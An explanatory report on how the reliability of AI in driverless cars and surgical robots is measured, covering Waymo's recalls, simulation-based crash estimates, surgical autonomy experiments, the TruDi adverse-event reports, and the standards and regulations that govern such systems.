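In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Violations continued after the fix, and an inquiry in November 2026 examined why. Waymo issued more recalls in 2026 over how its cars handled flooded roads and construction zones. US crash investigators also opened a case after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

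These failures are compatible with a low crash rate. Suppose that Waymo's cars illegally pass 1,000 stopped school buses, and that one such pass in 10,000 injures a child. The expected number of injuries is 0.1, while Waymo has had about 183 injury crashes of all kinds. The defect would barely change the crash rate, even though the cars would be repeatedly breaking a rule that protects children. Flooded roads likewise have little effect on the rate because they are rare, but they may be very dangerous to the passengers who encounter them.

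A shared software fault may cause every car in the fleet to pass a stopped bus in the same situation. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, perhaps more often. Comparing the two rates would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered, which crash records don't show.

A software update meant to stop cars from illegally passing stopped school buses needs its own evidence. If the cars illegally passed one stopped bus in 50 before the update, about 150 varied encounters without a violation would be needed to show with 95% confidence that the new rate is lower. Millions of ordinary miles after the update would add little evidence, because most include no stopped school bus.

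### Speeding up the miles in simulation

A simulator can create such encounters on demand. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source traffic simulator meant to find unknown dangers and estimate crash rates. The simulator starts with a model of normal traffic learned from recorded driving. The researchers then add rare hazards, such as a pedestrian who runs across the road against a red light. Each hazard has a condition that triggers it, a behaviour that follows, and a probability based on real crash data.

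To save time, the simulator makes these hazards more frequent when they are likely to challenge the car under test. An unbiased estimate has to correct for this by weighting each crash:

crash rate = (1/D) × Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = natural probability / simulated probability

If drivers naturally cut in dangerously in one of 10,000 encounters and the simulator makes them do so in one of 10, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. Sun and colleagues say their method estimates crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving. At 1,000 times faster, 275,000 simulated miles could replace RAND's 275 million, provided that the simulated traffic and its probabilities are accurate.

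Sun and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 runs that took 936 hours. They estimated 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles. They estimated that an average human driver crashes once in about 540,000 miles, so Autoware crashed roughly 2,000 times as often. They gave Autoware the correct positions of all objects and the state of the traffic lights, so the test covered planning but not sensing, and fog, glare or a false lidar signal could only have raised the crash rate.

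The paper presents Autoware's simulated crash rate as validation of TeraSim, but this number only shows that the simulator can produce an estimate. The paper doesn't compare it with Autoware's crash rate on real roads or give a confidence interval. Some crashes may also depend on how well the simulator models other drivers. In one example, the automated car braked hard when another vehicle cut in, then moved off slowly and was hit from behind by a simulated driver who failed to react.

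### How can anyone check a simulated crash rate?

Engineers can become overconfident in a driving system if the simulator is too easy, or look for faults that don't exist if its hazards are unrealistic. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the mismatch between simulation and reality. In 94% of them, researchers report a way to measure or validate how closely the two match, but only 61 studies combine different kinds of measures, such as the quality of sensor data, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Combining them matters because a simulator with realistic camera images may still not reproduce the situations in which a car would crash on the road.

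*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) introduces CrashSim, whose simulated crashes closely match the real proportions of 16 crash types. Part of this agreement is built in, because the generator uses the real proportions as one of its inputs. The simulation could also match these proportions while producing ten times too many crashes overall.

A stronger test would be to predict a real fleet's crash rate before seeing its record, then compare the predicted and actual rates for each type of crash. Waymo's data now make this possible for injury crashes, at least for someone with access to its software. The real record is still too small to check predictions about deaths.

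Waymo has also reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but reconstructions of human crashes can't show the kinds of crash that only an automated car would cause.

Simulation is easier to trust when the goal is to find faults. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 20,635 simulated tests on the planner of Baidu's Apollo driving system and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 causes. They fixed four of the causes, and those problems disappeared. The testing program deliberately searched for difficult situations, so the 520 failures don't mean that Apollo fails in 2.5% of all situations. But a developer can check and repair each fault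 without knowing how often it would occur on the road.

### Bad weather and attacks

Waymo's results come from cities without appreciable snow, so they don't show how its cars would handle a northern winter. Rain is also hard to assess. In the IIHS study, 2 of Waymo's 64 crashes (3%) happened on wet roads, compared with 5% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody can calculate wet-road crash rates from these percentages without knowing how many miles each group drove on wet roads.

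A fleet can also avoid the worst conditions. Claims Journal reports that Waymo suspended service in Atlanta after its cars had trouble with floods. Suspending service is a sensible way to protect passengers, but it leaves little evidence about how the cars drive in such weather. A good average safety record from days when the cars ran doesn't measure how they would perform if a storm arrived while they were on the road.

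The road data are even less informative about attacks. Neither Teoh and colleagues nor Jang sorted crashes by whether someone had interfered with a sensor, a sign or the software, and Waymo's crash categories don't cover this either. Even if no attack occurred in 271 million miles, the zero-failure bound would not apply, because it requires future miles to be similar to past ones, and an attacker can choose the place and time.

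## What evidence is there that AI in surgery is reliable?

Surgical AI has no record comparable to Waymo's 271 million miles. Robots trained to perform surgical steps themselves have worked on tissue outside the body and on a few live animals. Other systems assist the surgeon during an operation, for example by steering the camera, and researchers have judged them mostly by the quality of the view and the surgeon's workload. Surgeons already use software that marks anatomy or shows an instrument's position to guide operations on patients, but there is little evidence that it prevents injuries.

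### Eight gallbladders

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon exposes the duct and artery attached to it, clips and cuts both, and peels the organ off the liver. In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a learned policy did the clipping and cutting with a da Vinci robot. It succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders in the test without a person taking control. The gallbladders were outside the body, and none had been used in training.

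*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, describes the system's two networks. Every three seconds, the upper network takes the last five endoscope frames as input. It selects the next step, such as grabbing the gallbladder, and any correction the robot needs first, such as moving the right arm further right. The lower network turns the selected instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement. The robot paused for people to load clips and change tools, but completed all 17 steps on every gallbladder.

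The team trained the robot with about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 other gallbladders, according to the project page, *SRT-H* (2025). In some demonstrations, the operator deliberately put the robot in a bad position, for instance by missing a grasp, and then showed it how to recover. The robot needed this skill, for example, when the clip applier was heading for both tubes at once and the upper network redirected it to one.

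The upper network picked the right next step 97% of the time and the right correction 70% of the time. If the 97% rate holds during an operation, a five-minute run with 100 decisions would include about three wrong steps. The robot can retry a missed grasp but can't undo cutting the wrong tube, so the outcome depends on which decisions are wrong as well as how many.

Eight successes are also a small sample. By the zero-failure bound, they are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%, or a failure in almost one in three operations. Counting the 136 individual steps instead gives a lower bound of 97.8% per step, but at that rate the probability of completing all 17 steps of an operation is still only 69%.

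Most published estimates put serious bile duct injuries in keyhole gallbladder surgery at two to five per 1,000 operations. Showing that a robot stays below three per 1,000 would take about 1,000 operations without such an injury. Kim and colleagues compared their robot with one expert surgeon, and the robot moved less and more smoothly but took nearly 41% longer. They modified the instruments to go through the motions without clipping or cutting, so that the surgeon and the robot could work on the same tissue, and the comparison therefore provides no evidence about injuries.

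A Johns Hopkins researcher told the Guardian that the work was "really a full procedure", according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. The paper's term, "step-level autonomy", is more accurate, because the robot did not expose the duct and artery or detach the gallbladder from the liver. Many of the worst injuries in this operation happen because a surgeon misidentifies the ducts while exposing them.

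Tissue outside the body doesn't bleed or move with breathing. The team added red dye to imitate blood, and the policy still performed well even though it had not seen the dye in training. This tested whether the policy could handle a new colour, but not whether it could handle a bleeding vessel, which keeps covering the view and requires a response.

### Operations on live animals

In 2022, before SRT-H, a robot called STAR stitched the intestines of live pigs, using markers on the tissue and a plan fixed in advance. Axel Krieger, who worked on both systems, compares STAR to a car that follows a carefully mapped route, according to Neuroscience News' *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training*.

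In December 2025, the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) announced that a learned system had held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in a live animal. According to CUHK's *The surgeon's third hand* (2025), the system trained only in a simulator. Its success is encouraging because some simulated images are poor substitutes for real ones, but separate tasks are easier than a sequence in which an early error can spoil the later steps.

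On 24 December 2025, the Toumai robot, made by the Shanghai company MicroPort MedBot, operated on the bile duct of a 30-kilogram pig. News of Bahrain's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention* cites a company statement that the robot clamped and cut the duct itself, completed 88% of the procedure at the first attempt and corrected the rest. Firstpost's *China's AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* describes the robot slightly more cautiously as doing nearly the entire procedure. The percentage means little without the number of steps and a definition of a first attempt. One success in one animal is also compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%.

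In a widely reported experiment in July 2026, surgeons at the University of California San Diego used a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs with ordinary keyhole instruments. A surgeon controlled the robot from a console throughout, so the experiment isn't evidence about the reliability of AI. It tested the robot's arms, grip and control link, but not whether a machine can recognise a duct or decide where to cut.

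The humanoid's mechanical performance was mixed. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* reports that the team had to recalibrate the robots several times, which made the operations much longer than usual. In the second pig, some bile spilled and the liver bled slightly, according to Global Times' *US research team uses Unitree G1 humanoid robot to perform surgery*. One of the surgeons says the humanoid is as precise as a specialised surgical robot, but it did worse than a research version of the da Vinci in a standard exercise of moving small objects between pegs.

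The two accounts also differ on how much the robots did. The university says two humanoids worked side by side in one operation, but Global Times, drawing on the published paper, reports that a second humanoid held the camera and tissue only briefly. A human assistant worked at the bedside in both operations.

### Robots that assist

*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review, calls camera control a natural place to start automating surgery, because it relieves the surgeon of routine work without replacing surgical judgement. Errors are also less serious than they would be in cutting, since a surgeon who loses sight of the instruments can stop and move the camera.

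*An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that controlled the view throughout complete soft-tissue operations on living subjects. Compared with a human assistant, it gave a consistently better view, and participants reported a lower workload. Both are reasonable aims for a camera assistant, but neither shows whether the system reduces complications.

In open surgery, an assistant often keeps the loose thread taut and out of the way while the surgeon stitches. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested several learned policies on this task and concluded that robot assistance is feasible. The robot has to respond to the surgeon's hands as well as to tissue, so its reliability depends partly on the surgeon.

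### Does marking anatomy protect patients?

In 2022, Amin Madani and colleagues described a neural network that marks where it is dangerous to cut during gallbladder removal. The overlap between its danger zone and the one drawn by expert surgeons averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. The network classified 95% of pixels correctly, but this overstates how well it finds the danger zone, because most pixels in an image lie outside it.

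Overlap doesn't measure danger either. If the true zone covers 10,000 pixels and the network marks 7,100 of them and nothing else, the overlap is 0.71, whether the missing 2,900 pixels are a strip of liver at the edge or the bile duct. Even a perfect marking prevents an injury only if the surgeon would otherwise have cut in that zone and decides not to after seeing the marking.

All the surgical vision studies described so far measured overlap, correct labels, calibration or image similarity, and none counted injuries. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery*, a review, suggests that marking anatomy may reduce the mental load on surgeons, whose performance can vary with stress and fatigue. This is plausible, but only comparing operations with and without the markings can establish it. No randomised trial appears to have shown that such markings reduce bile duct injuries.

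Randomised trials have tested a related tool, which warns anaesthetists that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall. They measured low pressure by combining its depth and duration, averaged over the operation. In a 2020 trial by Marije Wijnberge and colleagues with 68 patients, the median was 0.10 mmHg with the warnings and 0.44 mmHg without them. A trial by Kamal Maheshwari and colleagues the same year, with 214 patients, found a median of 0.14 mmHg in both groups. Clinicians in the second trial often didn't act on the warnings, which may partly explain why the results differed. Low blood pressure is only a warning sign of harm, so these measurements don't show whether the tool prevented harm to patients.

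### The TruDi reports

TruDi is a navigation system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system, which had been on the market for about three years. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, examined what happened after this change.

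Before the change, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them allegedly after TruDi showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked fluid from around the brain, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

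Both stroke patients are suing, and one alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations, and Reuters could not verify them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link with the system or its AI.

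Reports about TruDi rose from under three a year to about 25, but this doesn't show that the rate of harm rose. The reports don't include the number of operations, and if surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the number of reports per operation would be unchanged. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident, while other incidents go unreported. A lawsuit or a news story can also prompt people to report events they would otherwise have ignored.

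The cause is just as uncertain. Acclarent said the machine learning identified parts of the anatomy and calculated the shortest valid path between two points. Most of the alleged injuries involve the position of an instrument, which navigation systems normally find by tracking the instrument and aligning it with a scan. A tracking or alignment fault might have nothing to do with the AI, although a software change could have affected both. Investigators would need the system's logs and scans from each operation to tell. The two stroke cases also involved the same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent at the time, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the device from the effects of how he or she used it.

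The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records a recall that began on 21 September 2023. A recall alone doesn't show that the AI was at fault, because companies also recall devices for problems with hardware, labels and conventional software.

Integra is right that the reports can't prove its product caused an injury, but they can't rule it out either, so they are useful mainly as a reason to investigate. The same is true of reports on AI devices in general. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports on products from the FDA's list of AI devices, and only 115 (8%) mention software, algorithms or programming. After 16 reports that Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms, the company reviewed the cases and concluded that its device had missed only one.

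### Why operations are not like miles

Even when the number of operations is known, comparing injury rates with and without AI can mislead because patients differ. Suppose that gallbladder removal injures the bile duct in 0.1% of straightforward cases and 1% of cases with severe inflammation. If surgeons use an AI system mostly for easy cases, and only 10% of those patients have severe inflammation, the injury rate with AI is 0.19%. If half the patients treated without AI have severe inflammation, the rate without it is 0.55%. The rate is 65% lower with AI even though the system made no difference. Waymo can adjust for the streets its cars use, but the severity of inflammation is harder to find in routine records than location.

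Harm from surgery can also appear late. A crash is usually obvious at once, whereas a damaged bile duct may narrow over months, and cancer left behind by an incomplete operation may take years to return. By then, the developer may have replaced the software several times.

Surgeons correct many of an AI system's errors, so the rate of patient injuries understates how often the system fails. If a network mislabels a duct in one operation out of 100 and the surgeon catches 19 of every 20 such errors, the errors harm at most one patient in 2,000. A robot that acts on the label without a surgeon checking it could harm far more. A study therefore has to record every correction as well as every injury.

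With practice, surgeons may also get better at using a new system, or come to rely on it. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors in Poland who had started to use AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they started using it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes could explain the drop. If the AI did cause it, a system that failed during a procedure would leave the patient with a doctor less practised at working without it.

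Finally, the human baseline in surgery is a team rather than a single operator. An assistant, a nurse and an anaesthetist can each notice a problem, and results vary between hospitals. A robot that does as well as one expert in a laboratory hasn't yet matched that team.

### From first patient to randomised trial

In 2009, Peter McCulloch and colleagues set out IDEAL, a framework for building up evidence about surgery in stages. Later work added a stage 0 for tests before first use in a patient.

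| Stage | Typical study | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Preclinical | Recorded video, phantoms, animals | Whether the system can do the task, and how it fails |
| 1. Idea | One or a few patients | Whether the procedure is possible in a person |
| 2a. Development | Up to a few dozen patients, method still changing | Practical problems and frequent complications |
| 2b. Exploration | Larger group, several surgeons | Learning curves, suitable patients, outcomes for a trial |
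| 3. Assessment | Usually a randomised trial | Effect on outcomes, compared with current practice |
| 4. Long-term study | Registry of routine operations | Rare or late harm, and changes over time |

SRT-H, the CUHK system and Toumai are all at stage 0. In 2022, Baptiste Vasey and colleagues published DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting the first small studies with real patients of software that advises clinicians. Researchers who follow it report how users were trained, how often they followed the advice, and what errors occurred. Such studies can reveal that surgeons misread or ignore a display, but they are too small to establish a low injury rate.

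Randomisation spreads difficult cases, such as inflamed gallbladders, across both groups, but a trial still needs many patients to measure rare harm. By the 47/p rule given earlier, showing that an AI system halves an injury rate of 0.3% takes about 15,700 patients in each group. US surgeons remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, according to the project page for *SRT-H*, so a trial of that size is conceivable, but it would be very expensive.

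A trial can be far smaller if it measures a common outcome. Before clipping, surgeons are supposed to obtain the "critical view of safety", in which they can see that only two structures enter the gallbladder. If an AI system raised the share of operations with a satisfactory view from 50% to 65%, a trial with about 170 patients in each group would probably detect the improvement. The trial would not show whether better views lead to fewer injuries, but a registry could check that over several years. The registry also has to record the software version used in each operation, because averaging results across versions would hide a fault introduced by an update.

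### Tests under smoke, blood and attack

As of early December 2026, no clinical study appears to have tested a surgical AI under deliberate degradation or attack. Jin and colleagues describe their telesurgery experiments, which used phantoms, as the first study of attacks on learned surgical policies. Tests with accidental disturbances have also been done only in the laboratory. The review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* reports that policies trained with randomly varied fluids remained robust when blood was present. The SRT-H team did a similar small-scale test with red dye.

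Researchers could test a surgical AI system during real operations by running it on a copy of the live video. Corrupting the video would be unethical if the system were guiding the surgeon, but researchers could add smoke, blur or an adversarial perturbation to the copy and record the output without showing it to the surgeon. This would expose the system to real anatomy, bleeding and breathing at no risk to the patient. Researchers would still need animal experiments to learn how errors build up when the system controls the robot, and simulated operations to learn whether a surgeon would notice a wrong marking in time.

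Public data would make it easier to repeat tests of surgical AI with disturbed input. *ImitateCholec* offers over 18,000 demonstrations of clipping and cutting from 34 pig gallbladders, including recovery manoeuvres. Any team can train a policy on them and then disturb its input.

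## What proof do regulators and standards require?

In Europe, the maker of a driverless car needs an authority's approval before selling it. In the United States, the maker certifies its own car, and the federal regulator intervenes later if it finds a defect. Surgical AI usually needs clearance or a certificate in both places. Few of these rules state how well a learned system must perform in fog, in smoke or under attack. Most leave the maker to set a target and argue that the system meets it.

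### A safety case for light fog

A safety case breaks a claim about the whole system into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Suppose a company wants its robotaxi to carry passengers at up to 30 miles an hour in light fog, with visibility of at least 200 metres. If the fog thickens, the car has to detect this and stop. The company claims that, in fog of any density, the car will detect at least 999 in 1,000 pedestrians in time to stop. On a wet road the car needs about 51 metres to stop, and at that distance light fog reduces the contrast in a camera's image to 47% of normal.

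The evidence in the table is invented, and the upper bounds come from the 3/n rule.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing: the car notices when visibility falls below 200 metres | 60 drives into fog banks, no failures | Failure rate of at most 5% |
| Detection: in light fog, it detects pedestrians at least 51 metres away | 3,000 approaches, no failures | Failure rate of at most 0.1% |
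| Fallback: once it notices dense fog, it stops in a safe place | 3,000 simulated and track tests, no failures | Failure rate of at most 0.1%, if the simulator is accurate |
| Security: outsiders can't alter its commands or software | Analysis of attack routes and a two-week intrusion test | No known way in, but no failure rate |

Sensing is the weakest of the claims that have a failure rate. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in five at 51 metres in dense fog. If the car also fails to notice 5% of fog banks, and the two failures are independent, it misses 1% of pedestrians in dense fog, ten times the target. The company needs 600 fog-bank tests without a failure to lower the bound on unnoticed fog banks to 0.5%, and so the bound on missed pedestrians to 0.5% × 20% = 0.1%. More tests in light fog wouldn't lower either bound.

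It is doubtful, though, that the monitor and the detector fail independently, because droplets on a lens could impair both. If the car missed the pedestrian in every fog bank it failed to notice, the company would need 3,000 such tests. It may be cheaper to slow the car down in any fog. At 15 miles an hour it can stop within 16 metres, and at that distance 62% of the contrast remains even in fog with a visibility of 100 metres.

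The security claim can't have a bound of this kind, because the next attacker may try an attack the testers didn't. The company should also explain what happens if false laser signals hide a pedestrian from the lidar when fog has already reduced what the camera can see.

This evidence is useful only if the tests resemble the streets where the car will drive. The National Academies say more generally that safety cases work when the system operates in environments similar to those its designers considered.

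### Standards for faults, fog and attackers

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken memory chip or a programming error. Makers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and whether a driver could still prevent harm. These ratings determine the hazard's class, from A to D. Because a robotaxi has no driver to step in, its hazards tend to get stricter classes. But if a network runs as trained and still misses a pedestrian in fog, that is not a fault under the standard.

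ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault. The maker tests conditions known to trigger errors, such as fog or low sun, and searches for others. It must then show that the remaining risk meets a criterion it has chosen and justified.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj designed their fog tests with this standard in mind. Simulated haze (visibility about 500 metres) raised their driving model's average planning error by only 6 centimetres, and dense fog (visibility about 100 metres) raised it by 9. A criterion based on this average would hardly distinguish haze from dense fog, although the model changed its explanation in 17% of clips in haze and 34% in dense fog. The researchers also tried six standard ways of cleaning the images, and none produced a statistically significant improvement.

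ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to the learned component itself. Makers derive safety requirements for the network, show that the training and test data cover them, and keep monitoring the network after release. The robotaxi's maker chooses its own detection threshold. It might require the network to detect 99.9% of pedestrians at 51 metres in light fog, and it would need enough foggy recordings to test this.

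UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products, covers the whole safety case. Developers must address each item in its long lists of hazards and weaknesses or justify leaving it out. The standard also calls for an independent assessment and for indicators that could show a claim to be wrong once the product is in use. One suitable indicator would be how often a car detects dense fog later than other cars on the same street.

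The cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to identify threats, rate their likely impact and the effort an attacker would need, and reduce the risk throughout the car's life. UN Regulation 155 makes such a process compulsory in the countries that apply it. An authority first certifies the maker's security management, for up to three years, and then approves each vehicle type. The EU has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024. The regulation's list of threats includes false satellite navigation signals, but neither document specifies how accurate a detector must remain under attack. Both were written mainly to protect a car's electronics, so they do not clearly cover attacks such as a printed pattern on a stop sign.

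### Approving a driverless car

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global requirements for automated driving, in two versions with the same technical content. One is UN Regulation 185, according to the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs. Countries that apply it accept each other's approvals. A UN official expected the regulation to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

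The other version is a global technical regulation, which the United States, China and Canada supported. It has no legal force until a country adopts it through its own rulemaking, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the draft requirements, which cover Level 3 and above. The maker must present a safety case showing that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and an authority or assessor reviews it. The maker must also monitor the cars in service and report significant safety events. UN News (2026) adds that test tools, including simulators, must meet strict credibility criteria.

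A careful driver is a stricter baseline than the average driver Waymo compares its cars with, and is harder to measure. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let each maker explain how it arrives at this baseline, without favoring any one method. Two companies could then satisfy the same rule with different estimates of how safely a careful person drives.

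The EU has rules for driverless vehicles that serve a set area, a fixed route or a car park. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires these vehicles to recognise conditions such as rain, poor light and fog, and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when they reach the limits of their design. Authorities use spot checks and tests to assess the manufacturer's safety argument, but the manufacturer remains responsible for safety. In March 2026, the Commission lifted the cap on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

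US carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags. As of May 2026, no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA sought comments on the UN draft in January, but the vote in June doesn't oblige the agency to adopt the rules. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes, and a 2025 revision gives them five days to report the most serious. Some states, including California, also require permits.

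Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to set safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and hiding safety information from the authorities can be a crime. The Act leaves the detailed tests to later regulations, and in 2025 the government planned to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. In *UN automated driving regulation*, Gardner (2026) expects the UN rules to help bring automated vehicles to British roads.

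### Clearing a surgical device

Most AI devices on the FDA's list reached the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one.

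This comparison with an older device doesn't set a minimum accuracy in smoke, in blood or under attack, and it often doesn't require a clinical trial. If the older device was never tested in smoke, matching it may prove little about how the new one performs there. Small losses can also add up. If reviewers accepted ten successive devices, each one percentage point less accurate than its predecessor, the last could be ten points less accurate than the original.

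The FDA can require specific tests for a type of device. For software that marks growths during a colonoscopy, its rules require tests of the algorithm's accuracy and of any video delay or loss of image quality the software causes. The delay and image-quality tests don't measure how well the software works on video that is already degraded.

A robot that removed gallbladders by itself would have no obvious predecessor, so it would probably need to go through one of the FDA's routes for new or high-risk devices. The staged surgical trials described earlier could supply the evidence.

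Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since March 2023 to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, provide updates, and list the device's software components. The list helps a hospital check whether a device contains a program with a known flaw, but it won't reveal a backdoor that an attacker has trained into a network. The section doesn't mention adversarial perturbations. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 discusses both them and data poisoning, but guidance isn't binding.

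Learned systems also change after clearance. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews future changes in advance, along with the tests each must pass, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new submission. A manufacturer might plan to retrain its duct detector on smokier video and release the result only if accuracy rises in smoke and doesn't fall on clean video from new patients. The plan should also include tests on video with blood, dim light and blur, because training a network on one kind of corruption can make it less accurate on another.

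In the EU, makers of most surgical AI need a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices. The Medical Device Regulation requires software to be reliable and repeatable, perform as intended, and follow the state of the art in information security. It also puts more weight on clinical evidence. A maker can use data from an equivalent device only if it has sufficient access to those data. Like the 510(k) process, the regulation sets no general accuracy requirement for degraded or attacked video.

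### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The text of the AI Act covers some of this gap. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lives. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and their security measures must address data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. The maker must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to also state the robustness and security the maker has tested.

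The law doesn't define "appropriate" with a number, a size of perturbation or a threat model. If one maker reported accuracy against changes of 2/255 per pixel and another against 8/255, a hospital couldn't compare the two. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage shared benchmarks, and technical standards are supposed to supply the details. Delays to those standards were one reason the EU postponed the duties, according to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

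Article 15 applies directly to medical AI that needs a notified body's certificate, alongside the device rules. The 2026 amendment lets the Commission limit overlapping duties where the device rules give equal protection. Vehicles are in a different part of the Act, so Article 15 doesn't bind carmakers directly, but the Commission has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

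The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. Duties for high-risk AI now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component". A component that only assists the user or adds convenience no longer counts, and the maker's stated purpose is decisive. A learned camera controller inside a surgical robot might therefore avoid the high-risk duties if its maker describes it purely as assistance. Software that is itself a medical device and needs a notified body's certificate can't avoid them this way.

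### Where the law gives a number

The EU's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles come closest to a numerical robustness threshold. If another vehicle cuts in, the automated one has to avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is at least

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the difference in speed, β the braking rate, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a car with belted passengers, β is 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds.

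The European Commission requires cars to meet these figures "independently of environmental conditions", so the threshold is the same in rain or fog. This is demanding, since a delay of 0.1 seconds is a single frame at ten frames a second. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in, which gives the car some time to prepare. On wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25, a car can brake at only about 2.5 m/s² and would need around 3.6 seconds. The manufacturer would have to reduce the car's speed on such roads or exclude them from its operational design domain.

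Makers choose that domain, which weakens the threshold because they can exclude any fog their cars can't handle. They may use different figures if they document and justify them. The 2022 text also requires a car driving at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in clear view and crossing at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian at first, the car must cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

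A footnote gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, about a third of the US rate calculated earlier for an average speed of 30 miles an hour. Manufacturers may use another measure.

None of the rules described here sets a minimum accuracy under adversarial perturbation. The limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour associated with class D of ISO 26262 applies to random hardware faults, so a manufacturer can't use it to show that a neural network withstands an attack.

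### Before or after the sale?

Supporters of self-certification argue that the maker knows its system best and that some failures appear only in large-scale use. Waymo, for example, issued recalls over school buses and flooded roads after problems emerged in service. A software update can also correct a whole fleet quickly. If a new system is safer than human drivers, a long approval process leads to deaths that the system could have prevented. No authority could verify a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour in advance through test driving alone. That would take 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years for 1,000 cars driving day and night.

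The case for prior approval is that people who never agreed to the risk may be hurt before the regulator acts. NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings in October 2024, after a fatal crash, and was still asking the company for test results in July 2026. An outside reviewer could ask for tests of such warnings before the cars are sold. A reviewer could also notice that the robotaxi company had tested only 60 fog banks.

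However, the value of an approval depends on the reviewer's reliability. Manufacturers choose and pay the notified body that reviews them. One notified body certified the quality system of the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone until regulators stopped it in 2010.

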